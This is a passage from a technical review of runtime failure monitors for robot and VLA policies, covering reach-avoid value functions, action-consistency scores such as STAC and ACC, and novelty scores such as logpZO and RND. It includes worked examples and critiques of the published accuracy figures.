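For each time $\tau$, the formula takes the larger of the worst failure margin so far and the goal margin at $\tau$. This value is at or below zero only if the robot is at its goal at $\tau$ and has stayed out of forbidden states until then. The outer minimum then takes the lowest value over the whole trajectory. The alarm threshold is therefore zero, at least for a perfect network.

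This value has a Bellman equation too:

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, h(s),\; \min\{\, l(s),\; V(s') \,\}\big\}$$

### One trajectory scored both ways

Suppose a cart clips a wall and reaches the goal one step later. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for the contact, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 (contact) | Step 2 (goal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal margin $l$ | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
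| Failure margin $h$ | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Worst $h$ so far | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Larger of $l$ and worst $h$ so far | 2 | 1 | **+0.1** |
| Reward | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Discounted reward | 0 | −0.475 | 0.9025 |

The smallest number in the fourth row is +0.1, so the reach-avoid monitor raises an alarm even though the robot reaches the goal after the contact. Working backwards with the Bellman equation gives the same answer. The value at step 2 is −0.2, the value at step 1 is max{0.1, min{1, −0.2}} = 0.1, and the value at step 0 is max{−0.4, min{2, 0.1}} = 0.1.

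The discounted rewards add up to 0.4275. If the alarm threshold is zero, the reward-sum monitor does not flag the rollout, because the reward at the goal outweighs the penalty.

A larger penalty reverses this result. With a penalty of $p$, the sum is $0.9025 - 0.95p$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds 0.95. In general, if the contact comes at step $i$ and the goal at step $j$, the penalty must exceed $\gamma^{\,j-i}$. A penalty of 1 is therefore enough for any route in this example, but only because the sole reward is a single 1 for reaching the goal. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up training, and each one changes the penalty the monitor needs.

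The zero threshold is also fragile. A cart that drives around forever without touching anything scores 0, while a cart that will reach the goal safely in 100 steps scores 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006. A learned network is unlikely to be accurate enough to separate these values. A discount factor closer to 1 widens the gap.

The reward sum does have an advantage when outcomes are uncertain, because a team that knows what risk of contact it will tolerate can work out the penalty $p$ from that risk. Suppose the cart always reaches the goal at step 2 but touches the wall with probability $q$. The expected sum is $0.9025 - 0.95pq$, so the monitor raises an alarm when $q$ exceeds $0.95/p$. With a penalty of 0.5, it never raises an alarm. With a penalty of 1.9, it raises one when the chance of contact is above 50%, and with 9.5, when the chance is above 10%.

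The deterministic reach-avoid formula offers no such setting because it assumes a single future for each state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes with a value that lower-bounds the probability of reaching the goal safely. It argues against measuring risk on accumulated returns because such returns do not explicitly capture the requirement to both reach the goal and avoid failure.

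### Why the reach-avoid equation needs a discount

The undiscounted Bellman equation can have wrong solutions. If a robot hovers in one place forever, with $l = 1$ and $h = -1$, it never reaches its goal, so the formula gives a value of 1. But because the next state is the same as the current one, the Bellman equation becomes $V = \max\{-1, \min\{1, V\}\}$, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. A network could therefore learn a value of −0.5, and the monitor would fail to flag the stuck robot.

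Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted form, which Jeong and colleagues adopted:

$$V(s) = \gamma \max\big\{h(s), \min\{l(s), V(s')\}\big\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), h(s)\}$$

The second term is the value the state would have if the rollout ended there. For the hovering robot, the equation becomes $V = \gamma V + (1-\gamma)$, whose only solution is 1. Hsu and colleagues proved that the update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two candidate value functions brings them closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. They also proved that the result errs on the cautious side and that raising $\gamma$ can make the error arbitrarily small.

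That caution can cause false alarms. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value of the wall-clipping rollout rises from 0.10 to 0.24, which leaves the verdict unchanged. If the cart instead clears the wall, with $h = -0.1$ at step 1, the undiscounted value is −0.10, a safe success. The discounted value is +0.06, because the two states far from the goal raise it, and the monitor gives a false alarm. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value returns to −0.10, but the ending-here terms still make up about 5% of the total weight over a 500-step rollout, so a success with a small margin can still score above zero.

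### How SALT trains its value network

Jeong and colleagues call their system SALT, for Safe ALTernatives. It trains one network for one finished policy, using the solver from Hsu and colleagues:

1. Write the margin functions $l$ and $h$ for the task.
2. Treat the requested goal as an extra part of the state that never changes, so that one network covers every request.
3. Warm up the network for 50,000 iterations on randomly sampled states, so that it learns $l$ and $h$ themselves.
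4. Run the policy in simulation from many states and goals, and apply the discounted Bellman update to each step. Training lasts 400,000 epochs, while $\gamma$ rises gradually from 0.9 to 0.9999.

The tests used a simulated vehicle driving through a narrow passage and the simulated arm that lifts a mug or bowl. The vehicle's policy was trained on demonstrations for only three destinations, but people could request any point along the far wall. The value network could still learn about the other destinations because it trained on what the policy did when given them.

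The method needs a simulator, or equations of motion, in which the policy can fail many times without damage. It also needs privileged state, which is exact information a camera does not directly provide, such as the position and orientation of the mug. The set of possible goals must be known in advance. Jeong and colleagues also assume a deterministic policy, which excludes the many current policies that generate actions from random noise. Because the value describes one particular policy, the network is out of date once that policy is retrained.

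The margin functions can also cause problems. For the arm, the published $h$ is the smaller of a true-or-false term for a closed gripper and the distance between hand and object minus 0.1, and it is meant to be positive when the gripper has closed on nothing. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, then $h$ is exactly 0 whenever the gripper is open and far from the object. The reach-avoid value can never be lower than $h$, so a perfect network would give every successful lift from such a start a value of exactly 0, which is the alarm threshold. The slightest error in the network's output would then determine whether the monitor raises an alarm. The code may differ from the formula, but anyone building such a monitor should check that safe states have a failure margin clearly below zero.

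### How often the network is wrong

Jeong and colleagues compared the network's predictions with what the policy then did. For the vehicle, they tested a grid of about a million combinations of position, heading and goal. For the arm, they sampled 1,000 starting points for each of ten random seeds. The first four rows below are joint shares as published, and the remaining rows are calculated from them.

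| | Navigation | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted success, policy succeeded | 55.51% | 59.98% |
| Predicted failure, policy failed | 39.48% | 14.55% |
| Predicted success, policy failed | 1.28% | 12.64% |
| Predicted failure, policy succeeded | 3.72% | 12.83% |
| TPR | 97% | 54% |
| FPR | 6% | 18% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The network for the arm predicted success or failure correctly about 75% of the time, but it missed almost half of the failures. The policy succeeded from 73% of the starting points, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate.

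The comparison with navigation overstates how much worse the monitor does on the arm. For the arm, Jeong and colleagues deliberately sampled starting points where the network's value was close to zero, which are the hardest to classify, while the navigation grid covered easy and hard states alike. They attribute the drop to the arm's 20-dimensional state and the difficulty of grasping. The sampling must also account for some of the drop, but the results don't show how much.

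### ThriftyDAgger and the risk of not finishing

The earlier *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) needs no separate failure margin because its monitor predicts only whether the robot will reach its goal. The monitor uses a function $Q(s,a)$, trained to estimate the discounted probability of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The training target is 1 if the robot is at the goal and $\gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$ otherwise, where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action there. A rollout that is certain to succeed in $n$ steps therefore scores $\gamma^n$. The risk is $1 - Q$, and the robot asks a person for help when the risk exceeds a threshold.

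The robot also asks for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees, as in EnsembleDAgger. Hoque and colleagues combined this test with a learned risk function because the risk function is reliable only near the states it was trained on. The ensemble flags unfamiliar states, while the risk function flags familiar states where the task requires precision, such as when a ring is wedged against the cylinder it should slide over.

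The user chooses a budget, such as requests at 1% of time steps, and the method sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of its score over the states visited so far. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, disagreement triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, both close to the budget.

With help available, the full method finished 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 18 of 20 without the risk function and 12 of 20 without the disagreement score. The scores also decided which human corrections each policy trained on, so the three versions ended up with different policies. The larger drop without the disagreement score may therefore reflect differences in training as well as in monitoring. Without help, the policies succeeded in 73, 49 and 49 of 100 attempts, respectively. None of these figures is a TPR or FPR.

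Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) used the risk function as a baseline in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* and found that its $Q$ values tended to rise as the robot progressed through the task. A fixed threshold therefore gave false alarms at the beginning and missed failures near the end. Discounting alone would produce this pattern. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot 100 steps from certain success has a $Q$ of 0.37, while a robot 10 steps from the end with an even chance of success has a $Q$ of 0.45 and so looks safer. A threshold that changes during the rollout can correct for this.

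### Imagining the next ten steps

Liu and colleagues also objected that learned risk functions need examples of failure, and making a robot fail on purpose can be expensive or dangerous. Their monitor instead learns from the moments when a person supervising the robot steps in.

It compresses the camera images into a short vector, the latent state, and learns a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The policy works on the same latent states. The monitor can therefore alternate between policy and model to imagine what comes next without simulating any images. At each check, it imagines 200 possible futures of 10 steps each and applies two tests:

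1. If the imagined states lie too far, on average, from their nearest neighbours in the human demonstrations, the situation counts as unfamiliar and the robot asks for help.
2. Otherwise, a classifier estimates the probability of failure, averaged over the futures. The robot asks for help if this exceeds 0.6 at 5 of the last 10 steps, which filters out momentary spikes.

The classifier treats the states just before each human intervention as failures. This requires no actual failures, but someone has to watch the robot throughout the first round of deployment.

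In the third round, the robot and its human helper together completed 92.5% of attempts at packing coffee pods with a real arm, compared with 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger with about the same number of interventions. On a real gear-assembly task, they completed 82.9%, compared with 70.0% for ThriftyDAgger. One person supervised each task, so that person's habits could partly explain these gaps.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the alarms matched a supervisor's judgement, step by step. They took all the steps that the monitor, the supervisor or both had marked, and calculated the share that both had marked. Across the four tasks, this share was 21% to 32% for their monitor and 4% to 20% for ThriftyDAgger. The test favours monitors trained on human interventions over those trained on task outcomes.

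### ReAP: scoring the result of the next actions

Two monitors from 2026 also predict the result of an action before the robot takes it, but they look ahead by at most one action chunk. Both train directly on recorded rollouts labelled by whether they ended in success or failure, without using a Bellman equation.

*ReAP* has a detector that scores the current camera image and a predictor that scores the expected result of the policy's next actions. The detector passes the image through a frozen, general-purpose vision network (DINOv2), compresses the output to 256 numbers, and estimates the risk from them. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one, since nobody has labelled the moment of failure and the early images usually look normal.

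The predictor then learns to estimate the summary after the proposed actions, and the detector's final layer turns this estimate into a risk score. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its own threshold, which varies with time.

*ReAP* mainly evaluates monitors by the average of the true negative rate and a time-weighted true positive rate, in which a failure flagged after 40% of the rollout counts as 0.6 of a detection. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the start of the rollout scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm.

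| Policy and simulated benchmark | Detector alone | Predictor alone | Both | Best other monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

Much of this lead comes from earlier alarms. On ordinary balanced accuracy, which ignores timing, the combined monitor scored highest only on Fast-WAM (0.779 against 0.636). In each of the other three settings, another monitor beat it by 0.01 to 0.04.

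The predictor looks ahead, but it beat the detector by only 0.005 to 0.014, which is within the variation between training runs. For OpenVLA, it predicts only one action ahead, so the predicted scene is nearly the same as the current one.

To test the role of the actions, the team retrained the predictor with every action set to zero, and its score fell from 0.683 to 0.520. The detector scored 0.671 from the image alone, so a predictor without actions could have done about as well by leaving the current summary unchanged. The low score therefore suggests that this version trained badly, and the drop is not strong evidence that the actions matter. The team also gave the original predictor actions from a different rollout of the same task. The score fell to 0.618, while the error in the predicted summary grew by only 7%. The predictor does use the actions, but how much they add beyond the current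 image remains unclear.

In tests on a real robot, the combined monitor had the highest time-weighted score on two of three tasks, stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718). On the third, folding cloth, it scored 0.603, while SAFE, a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations, scored 0.624. Each task had only 40 test rollouts.

### Foresight: following the whole history

A single image is often ambiguous in a long task. If a cup is on the table, the robot may not have tried to pick it up yet, or it may have just failed to grasp it. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the whole history of the rollout.

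Their monitor builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model, or network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. They kept its image encoder unchanged and retrained the part that takes in actions on recordings of the robot. For each new action chunk, the world model predicts the resulting latent state. A small Transformer, a network that processes sequences, takes all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score. During training, every step of a failed rollout is labeled "failure". The score therefore roughly estimates the probability that the attempt will fail, much like an undiscounted reward sum with a single reward at the end.

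| Benchmark | Steps in an average success | AUROC | Best other AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Best other balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The AUROC figures are more trustworthy here because they don't depend on a chosen threshold. For each method, Zhang and colleagues tried 15 threshold settings and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, apparently on the same data splits as the reported results. This makes every method look better than it is, and a team would need labelled failures to repeat it. By AUROC, the monitor's advantage is small and appears mainly on the longest tasks.

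Rollout length may also have helped. The Transformer receives each step's position in the sequence, so it could learn that a rollout still running after a certain time has probably failed. The tests on a small real arm largely rule this out, because every rollout for a given policy had the same number of action chunks. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.93 there with the ACT policy and 0.87 with π0.5. A version that scored each prediction without the history got 0.50 and 0.55.

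The monitor doesn't use the policy's internals, so Zhang and colleagues could train it on rollouts of one policy and test it on another. Its AUROC was 0.94 when trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT, but only 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. They suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes misses an object, goes on to the next one and comes back, while ACT seldom recovers. A monitor trained only on ACT would classify the first miss as a failure.

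In one of these transfer tests, the monitor was trained on a policy called π0-FAST and tested on OpenVLA, where it had an AUROC of 0.64 but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. A fixed threshold could not produce both figures, because a balanced accuracy of 0.90 requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. If both are right, the difference must come from the threshold, which changes over the rollout, whereas the AUROC uses only each rollout's highest score. Elapsed time could then account for much of the monitor's apparent success.

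The world model is also slow. One check takes 184 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200, including 123 for the image encoder. *ReAP*'s detector takes about 10 milliseconds on an older A800, and its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 needs to produce its actions. Foresight only has to run once per action chunk, so it can keep up with a slow arm, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit fast movements or an onboard computer.

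### Progress models as value functions for VLAs

SALT requires exact object positions, so it is hard to use with a VLA, which works from camera images. A progress model, which is similar to a value function, avoids this problem by estimating from video of the attempt how much of the task the robot has completed. The estimate should rise steadily in a success and stall in a failure.

*ReAP* turned one such model, RoboMeter, into a failure monitor. RoboMeter had already been trained on a large collection of robot recordings, and *ReAP* fine-tuned it on its own rollouts. Every four frames, the model estimated progress from eight images of the attempt so far. The monitor raised an alarm if the estimate fell below a limit taken from successful rollouts at the same point in time.

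RoboMeter was almost as accurate as *ReAP*'s detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.739 versus 0.744 on OpenVLA and 0.831 versus 0.838 on π0. But it took 109 milliseconds per check, about eleven times as long. It also gave high progress scores to some failed rollouts, which the team thinks may be because it overlooks fine visual details.

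## Monitors of action consistency and unfamiliar observations

Value-based monitors need a simulator, recordings of failures or a person who steps in when the robot goes wrong. A team that has only successful rollouts can instead measure how far the current rollout departs from them. Consistency scores compare the policy's latest plan with the one it made a moment earlier, while novelty scores compare the robot's observations with familiar ones.

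### STAC and the overlap between action chunks

Agia and colleagues' consistency score, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), compares the unexecuted end of one action chunk with the start of the next, which covers the same moments. When the scene develops as it did in training, the new chunk roughly continues the old one. If, for example, a mug slips, the old chunk no longer fits the scene and the new one usually differs from it. STAC is a closed-loop monitor because its score depends on what happened after the robot acted.

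Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would often give a false alarm. Suppose a cart's policy steers left or right of an obstacle with equal probability. Even if nothing in the scene has changed, two independent draws will disagree half the time. STAC instead draws a batch of 32 to 256 chunks at every prediction and compares the old batch with the new one. One of the distances it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

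$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are overlapping parts of chunks from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are from the new batch, and $\kappa$ is a similarity between 0 (very different) and 1 (identical). If $\kappa$ is 1 for two chunks that pass on the same side and 0 otherwise, the cart gives these distances:

| Old batch | New batch | Calculation | Distance |
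| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 | 2 |

A cart that switches sides at the last moment correctly gets the highest distance. But a cart that settles on one side also gets a distance above zero, although every successful rollout includes this choice. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* criticises STAC for typically treating the moment of choosing as uncertain.

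Agia and colleagues tested STAC, which compares whole batches of samples, against a simpler method that measures the distance from the unexecuted part of the old chunk to the most similar new sample. On simulated boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the simpler method falsely flagged 73% of successful rollouts, while STAC with MMD flagged 7%. Both caught at least 99% of the failures. Replacing MMD with a KL divergence made little difference.

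### Why STAC adds up the distances

STAC's score after $j$ comparisons is the sum of all the distances so far:

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat D_i$$

The alarm goes off when this sum passes a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful rollouts.

Suppose a normal successful run takes 30 comparisons and the threshold is 0.75. The distance is 0.10 when the cart settles on a side and 0.02 at each of the other 29 comparisons, so the final sum is 0.68.

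| Rollout | Distance at each comparison | Largest distance | When the sum passes 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal success | 0.02, and once 0.10 | 0.10 | Never |
| Constant jitter | 0.03 | 0.03 | Comparison 26 |
| Steady but stuck | 0.02 | 0.02 | Comparison 38 |

A threshold on individual distances would have to be above 0.10 to avoid flagging the normal success, so it would never detect the jitter. The sum detects the jitter because the small excess builds up. The sum also detects policies that make normal-sized changes of plan too often.

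The alarm for the stuck cart is correct, but only elapsed time caused it, so a slow success would set it off too. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* compared running totals with sums over a short sliding window. Running totals could be more accurate, but they raised alarms much later and did best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes.

STAC also depends on how often the policy predicts. On Push-T, it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 actions between predictions, 78% with 4 and 61% with 2. Agia and colleagues attribute the drop to how little the scene changes in two actions. If the robot executes the whole chunk before predicting again, or the policy predicts only one action at a time, consecutive predictions don't overlap and STAC cannot be used.

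### Three ways to measure novelty

Two photographs of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel, so novelty scores usually work on an embedding, the list of numbers that a vision network computes from an image. The simplest scores measure how far the current embedding $z$ lies from those in successful rollouts. The Mahalanobis distance does this with their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

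$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The covariance adjusts the distance for how much each number normally varies. If two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 in the first alone gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second alone gives a distance of 5. A related score, PCA-kmeans, compresses the embeddings, groups the familiar ones into 64 clusters and measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest cluster centre.

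Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network $g$ keeps its random starting weights, so its outputs are meaningless but fixed. The predictor $f$ learns to reproduce those outputs on familiar data. The score for an observation $o$ is the remaining error, $\lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$. This error is usually larger for unfamiliar observations, for the same reason that the copies in an ensemble disagree. Unlike an ensemble, RND doesn't require a second copy of the policy.

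A density score estimates how likely an observation is among the familiar ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced one called logpZO, which uses flow matching in the opposite direction from a policy, from data to noise:

1. Pair each familiar observation $O$ with random noise $Z$, and train a network $f$ to predict $Z - O$ from points on the line between them.
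2. For a new observation, take one full step towards the noise: $\hat Z = O + f(O, 0)$, where 0 is the flow time at the data end.
3. Use the squared length $\lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$ as the score.

Xu and colleagues reason that the network maps familiar observations to what looks like ordinary noise and unfamiliar ones to points too far from zero. This holds if the network follows the flow in many small steps. With a single step and independently drawn noise, the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$, because the noise averages zero and $O$ contains no information about it. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar observation a score of zero. This single-step version of logpZO measures the network's error on a task it learned from familiar data, much as RND does.

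### Unfamiliar scenes and failures are different things

All three methods are limited because unfamiliar observations do not reliably predict failure. A robot may close an unfamiliar box without difficulty, or drop a mug in a kitchen that looks exactly like the training data.

Agia and colleagues found that embedding-distance monitors both raised false alarms and missed failures in the box-closing task. With unfamiliar box sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, but three of these monitors flagged all of those successes. Under familiar conditions, the monitor that used the policy's own embedding caught only 25% of failures. The 25% figure is based on few failures, since the policy succeeded 91% of the time. On Push-T, embedding distance worked well because the unfamiliar blocks were the ones on which the policy tended to fail.

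A test that causes failures by changing the scene can therefore make a novelty score look better at detecting failures than it is. Counting false alarms among successful runs in changed scenes reveals the problem, as it did for logpZO and RND on LIBERO-Plus.

### FAIL-Detect: nine scores on the same rollouts

Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with eight other scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Six of the nine require a network trained on successful demonstrations, and the other three are post-hoc, meaning they need no extra network.

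| Score | Type | What a high score indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| logpZO | Learned | The observation maps to noise unusually far from zero |
| lopO | Learned | The observation itself has a low estimated density |
| RND | Learned | The predictor copies the random network badly for this observation and action chunk |
| CFM | Learned | The path from observation to noise is curved instead of straight |
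| NatPN | Learned | A classifier is uncertain which cluster the observation belongs to |
| DER | Learned | A single network is uncertain about the right action |
| SPARC | Post-hoc | The planned motion is jerky |
| STAC | Post-hoc | Successive action chunks disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | Post-hoc | The observation is far from every familiar cluster |

The simulated tests used four robomimic tasks: placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. For a flow-matching policy, each task had 1,000 test rollouts under familiar conditions and 2,000 in which the camera shifted up 10 centimetres partway through. A diffusion policy, which also turns noise into actions step by step, had 125 and 250 rollouts under the same two conditions. In the physical tests, a two-armed robot folded a towel or wiped up a spill, with 20 or 50 rollouts per setting.

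Picking the best score separately for each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the physical robot. A team has to choose its score beforehand, so it should expect lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues show the underlying TPRs and TNRs only as bar charts and summarise them by ranking the scores. In simulation, logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. These 16 comparisons cover only eight settings, because each setting is counted twice, once by balanced accuracy and once by a weighted accuracy calculated from the same TPR and TNR.

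The weighted accuracy multiplies the TPR by the share of successful rollouts and the TNR by the share of failures, so it mainly measures the TPR when the policy usually succeeds. On the nut task, the policy succeeded about 90% of the time, so STAC's weighted accuracy of 0.38 means that it caught roughly 31% to 42% of failures. Its average alarm came at step 352, while successful rollouts took 151 steps.

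Much of that delay came from using one fixed threshold for a sum that grows throughout the rollout. With a threshold that changed over time, STAC's average alarm on the nut task came at step 119. Its weighted accuracy rose to 0.76, which implies a TPR between 73% and 84%. Alarms came earlier in all eight settings, but accuracy improved in only five. In the hammer task with a shifted camera, accuracy dropped from 0.72 to 0.46.

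The learned scores were also much faster to compute. On the nut task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per prediction, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it had to draw 256 action chunks. STAC was too slow for the physical robot, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the tests on that robot. In those tests, logpZO had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, but the samples were small. One version of the spill test contained only 2 failures among 20 rollouts, so missing one failure lowered the TPR by 50 percentage points.

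Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. These scores could miss a failure visible only in the images, such as a badly folded towel.

### FIPER: novelty combined with action-chunk entropy

*Failure Prediction at Runtime* tries to separate harmless novelty from failure by requiring two warning signs before an alarm. Its monitor, FIPER, applies RND to the policy's own embedding of the observation to detect unfamiliar observations, and it measures how scattered the policy's planned actions are.

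The measure of scatter is action-chunk entropy (ACE). The monitor draws a batch of chunks for the current observation and converts each action into a predicted position of the robot's hand. For each future step, it divides the space into cells and counts the share $p_{i,c}$ of samples for step $i$ that fall into cell $c$. The score is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

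Suppose half the policy's samples for one step put a cart at −1 (left of an obstacle) and half at +1 (right of it). The variance is 1 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the policy is instead confused and spreads its samples evenly over eight cells between −1 and +1, the variance falls to about 0.33 but the entropy rises to 3 bits. The confusion therefore has higher entropy but lower variance than the harmless choice between two routes.

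Entropy reduces the effect of harmless choices but doesn't eliminate it. Six equally good positions in separate cells would give 2.6 bits, nearly as much as the confused cart. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on a bad grasp has an entropy near zero, just as the copies in an ensemble can all agree on a bad grasp.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two physical ones. Detection times are shares of the maximum rollout length.

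| Task | Successes for calibration | Test rollouts | Balanced accuracy of FIPER | Detection time of FIPER | Best earlier score | Its balanced accuracy | Its detection time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting blocks into boxes | 50 | 400 | 0.66 | 0.32 | logpZO | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Stacking blocks | 50 | 800 | 0.73 | 0.28 | PCA-kmeans | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Push-T | 50 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.32 | STAC | 0.71 | 0.52 |
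| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 10 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.33 | STAC | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 10 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.27 | logpZO | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Average | | | 0.78 | 0.30 | logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |

FIPER had an average TPR of 91% and an average TNR of 65%, so it flagged about a third of the successes as failures. A stricter method of setting the thresholds lowered the average TPR to 72% and raised the average TNR to 84%.

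The evidence that combining the two scores helps is weaker than it appears from the averages, because all of the improvement over ACE alone came from the two physical tasks, which had 40 test rollouts between them. Over the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 test rollouts, FIPER and ACE alone both had an average balanced accuracy of 0.70.

Both scores are sums over a sliding window of recent predictions. When the team used only the latest prediction, isolated spikes set off false alarms in most successful rollouts, and alarms came only slightly earlier. A window is therefore a reasonable compromise between a single value and STAC's running total. The team chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same five tasks, so performance on a new task may be lower.

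### VLA-FAIL: two inexpensive scores for large policies

STAC and ACE need many action chunks at every prediction, which takes a lot of computation with a VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that even 32 samples were too many to run in real time on the two VLAs tested, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. Its monitor calculates a consistency score and a novelty score with hardly any extra computation, and raises an alarm if either passes its threshold.

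Action chunk consistency (ACC) compares the single chunk the policy has just produced with the unexecuted part of the previous one. It takes the average difference in hand position over the overlap, separately for each of the three directions, and divides it by the range of movement planned in that direction. A one-centimetre mismatch thus counts as 0.5 if the hand is due to move two centimetres and as 0.05 if it is due to move twenty. ACC then averages the directions and smooths the result over time:

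$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat s_t$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the new value and $s_t$ is the smoothed score. If $\hat s_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.10 after one prediction, 0.41 after five and 0.65 after ten. Smoothing therefore limits the effect of a single change of plan, but it also delays the alarm that persistent replanning sets off.

Last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD) applies the distance formula to the activations just before the policy's final layer, which turns them into actions. In a flow-matching policy, these activations depend on the random starting noise as well as the observation, so LLMD uses the same noise every time and takes the activations at the start of the flow. It calculates a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk from the policy's fine-tuning data. The score is the largest squared distance at any position.

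Seligmann and colleagues tested six physical tasks, including stacking, opening drawers and kitchen work, with roughly 80 rollouts for each policy, and also used LIBERO-Plus. Their main results are areas under curves, which don't give a TPR or TNR at a fixed threshold. One is the area under the precision–recall curve, where recall is another name for the TPR. A perfect monitor would score 1 and a random one roughly the share of rollouts that failed, so only values in the same row of this table are comparable. The rows for physical tasks are averages calculated from the published results for each task.

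| Tasks | Policy | ACE | STAC | ACC | LLMD | ACC and LLMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six physical tasks | X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Six physical tasks | π0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In these averages, ACC alone did at least slightly better than the combination in every row, and clearly better on the physical tasks with π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues still argue that only the combination works well on nearly all tasks. It did help on some, such as drawer opening with X-VLA, where the combination reached 0.91, compared with 0.83 for ACC and 0.90 for LLMD.

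The case for adding LLMD to ACC is stronger on the team's other measure, which plots detection time against precision and treats a missed failure as if it were detected at the end of the rollout. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, ACC with LLMD scored 0.18, ACC alone 0.27 and STAC 0.31, even though STAC had the best precision–recall result. With π0.5, adding LLMD gave no such advantage. The combination scored 0.47 and ACC alone 0.46 on LIBERO-Plus, and both scored 0.31 on the physical tasks.

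The ablations support several design choices. Using a single mean and covariance for all positions in the chunk worsened LLMD's timing score on the drawer task with X-VLA from 0.19 to 0.24. Removing the adjustment for planned movement worsened ACC's score on one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks from 0.28 to 0.38. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with RND or logpZO did not improve the timing score on average and required training another network.

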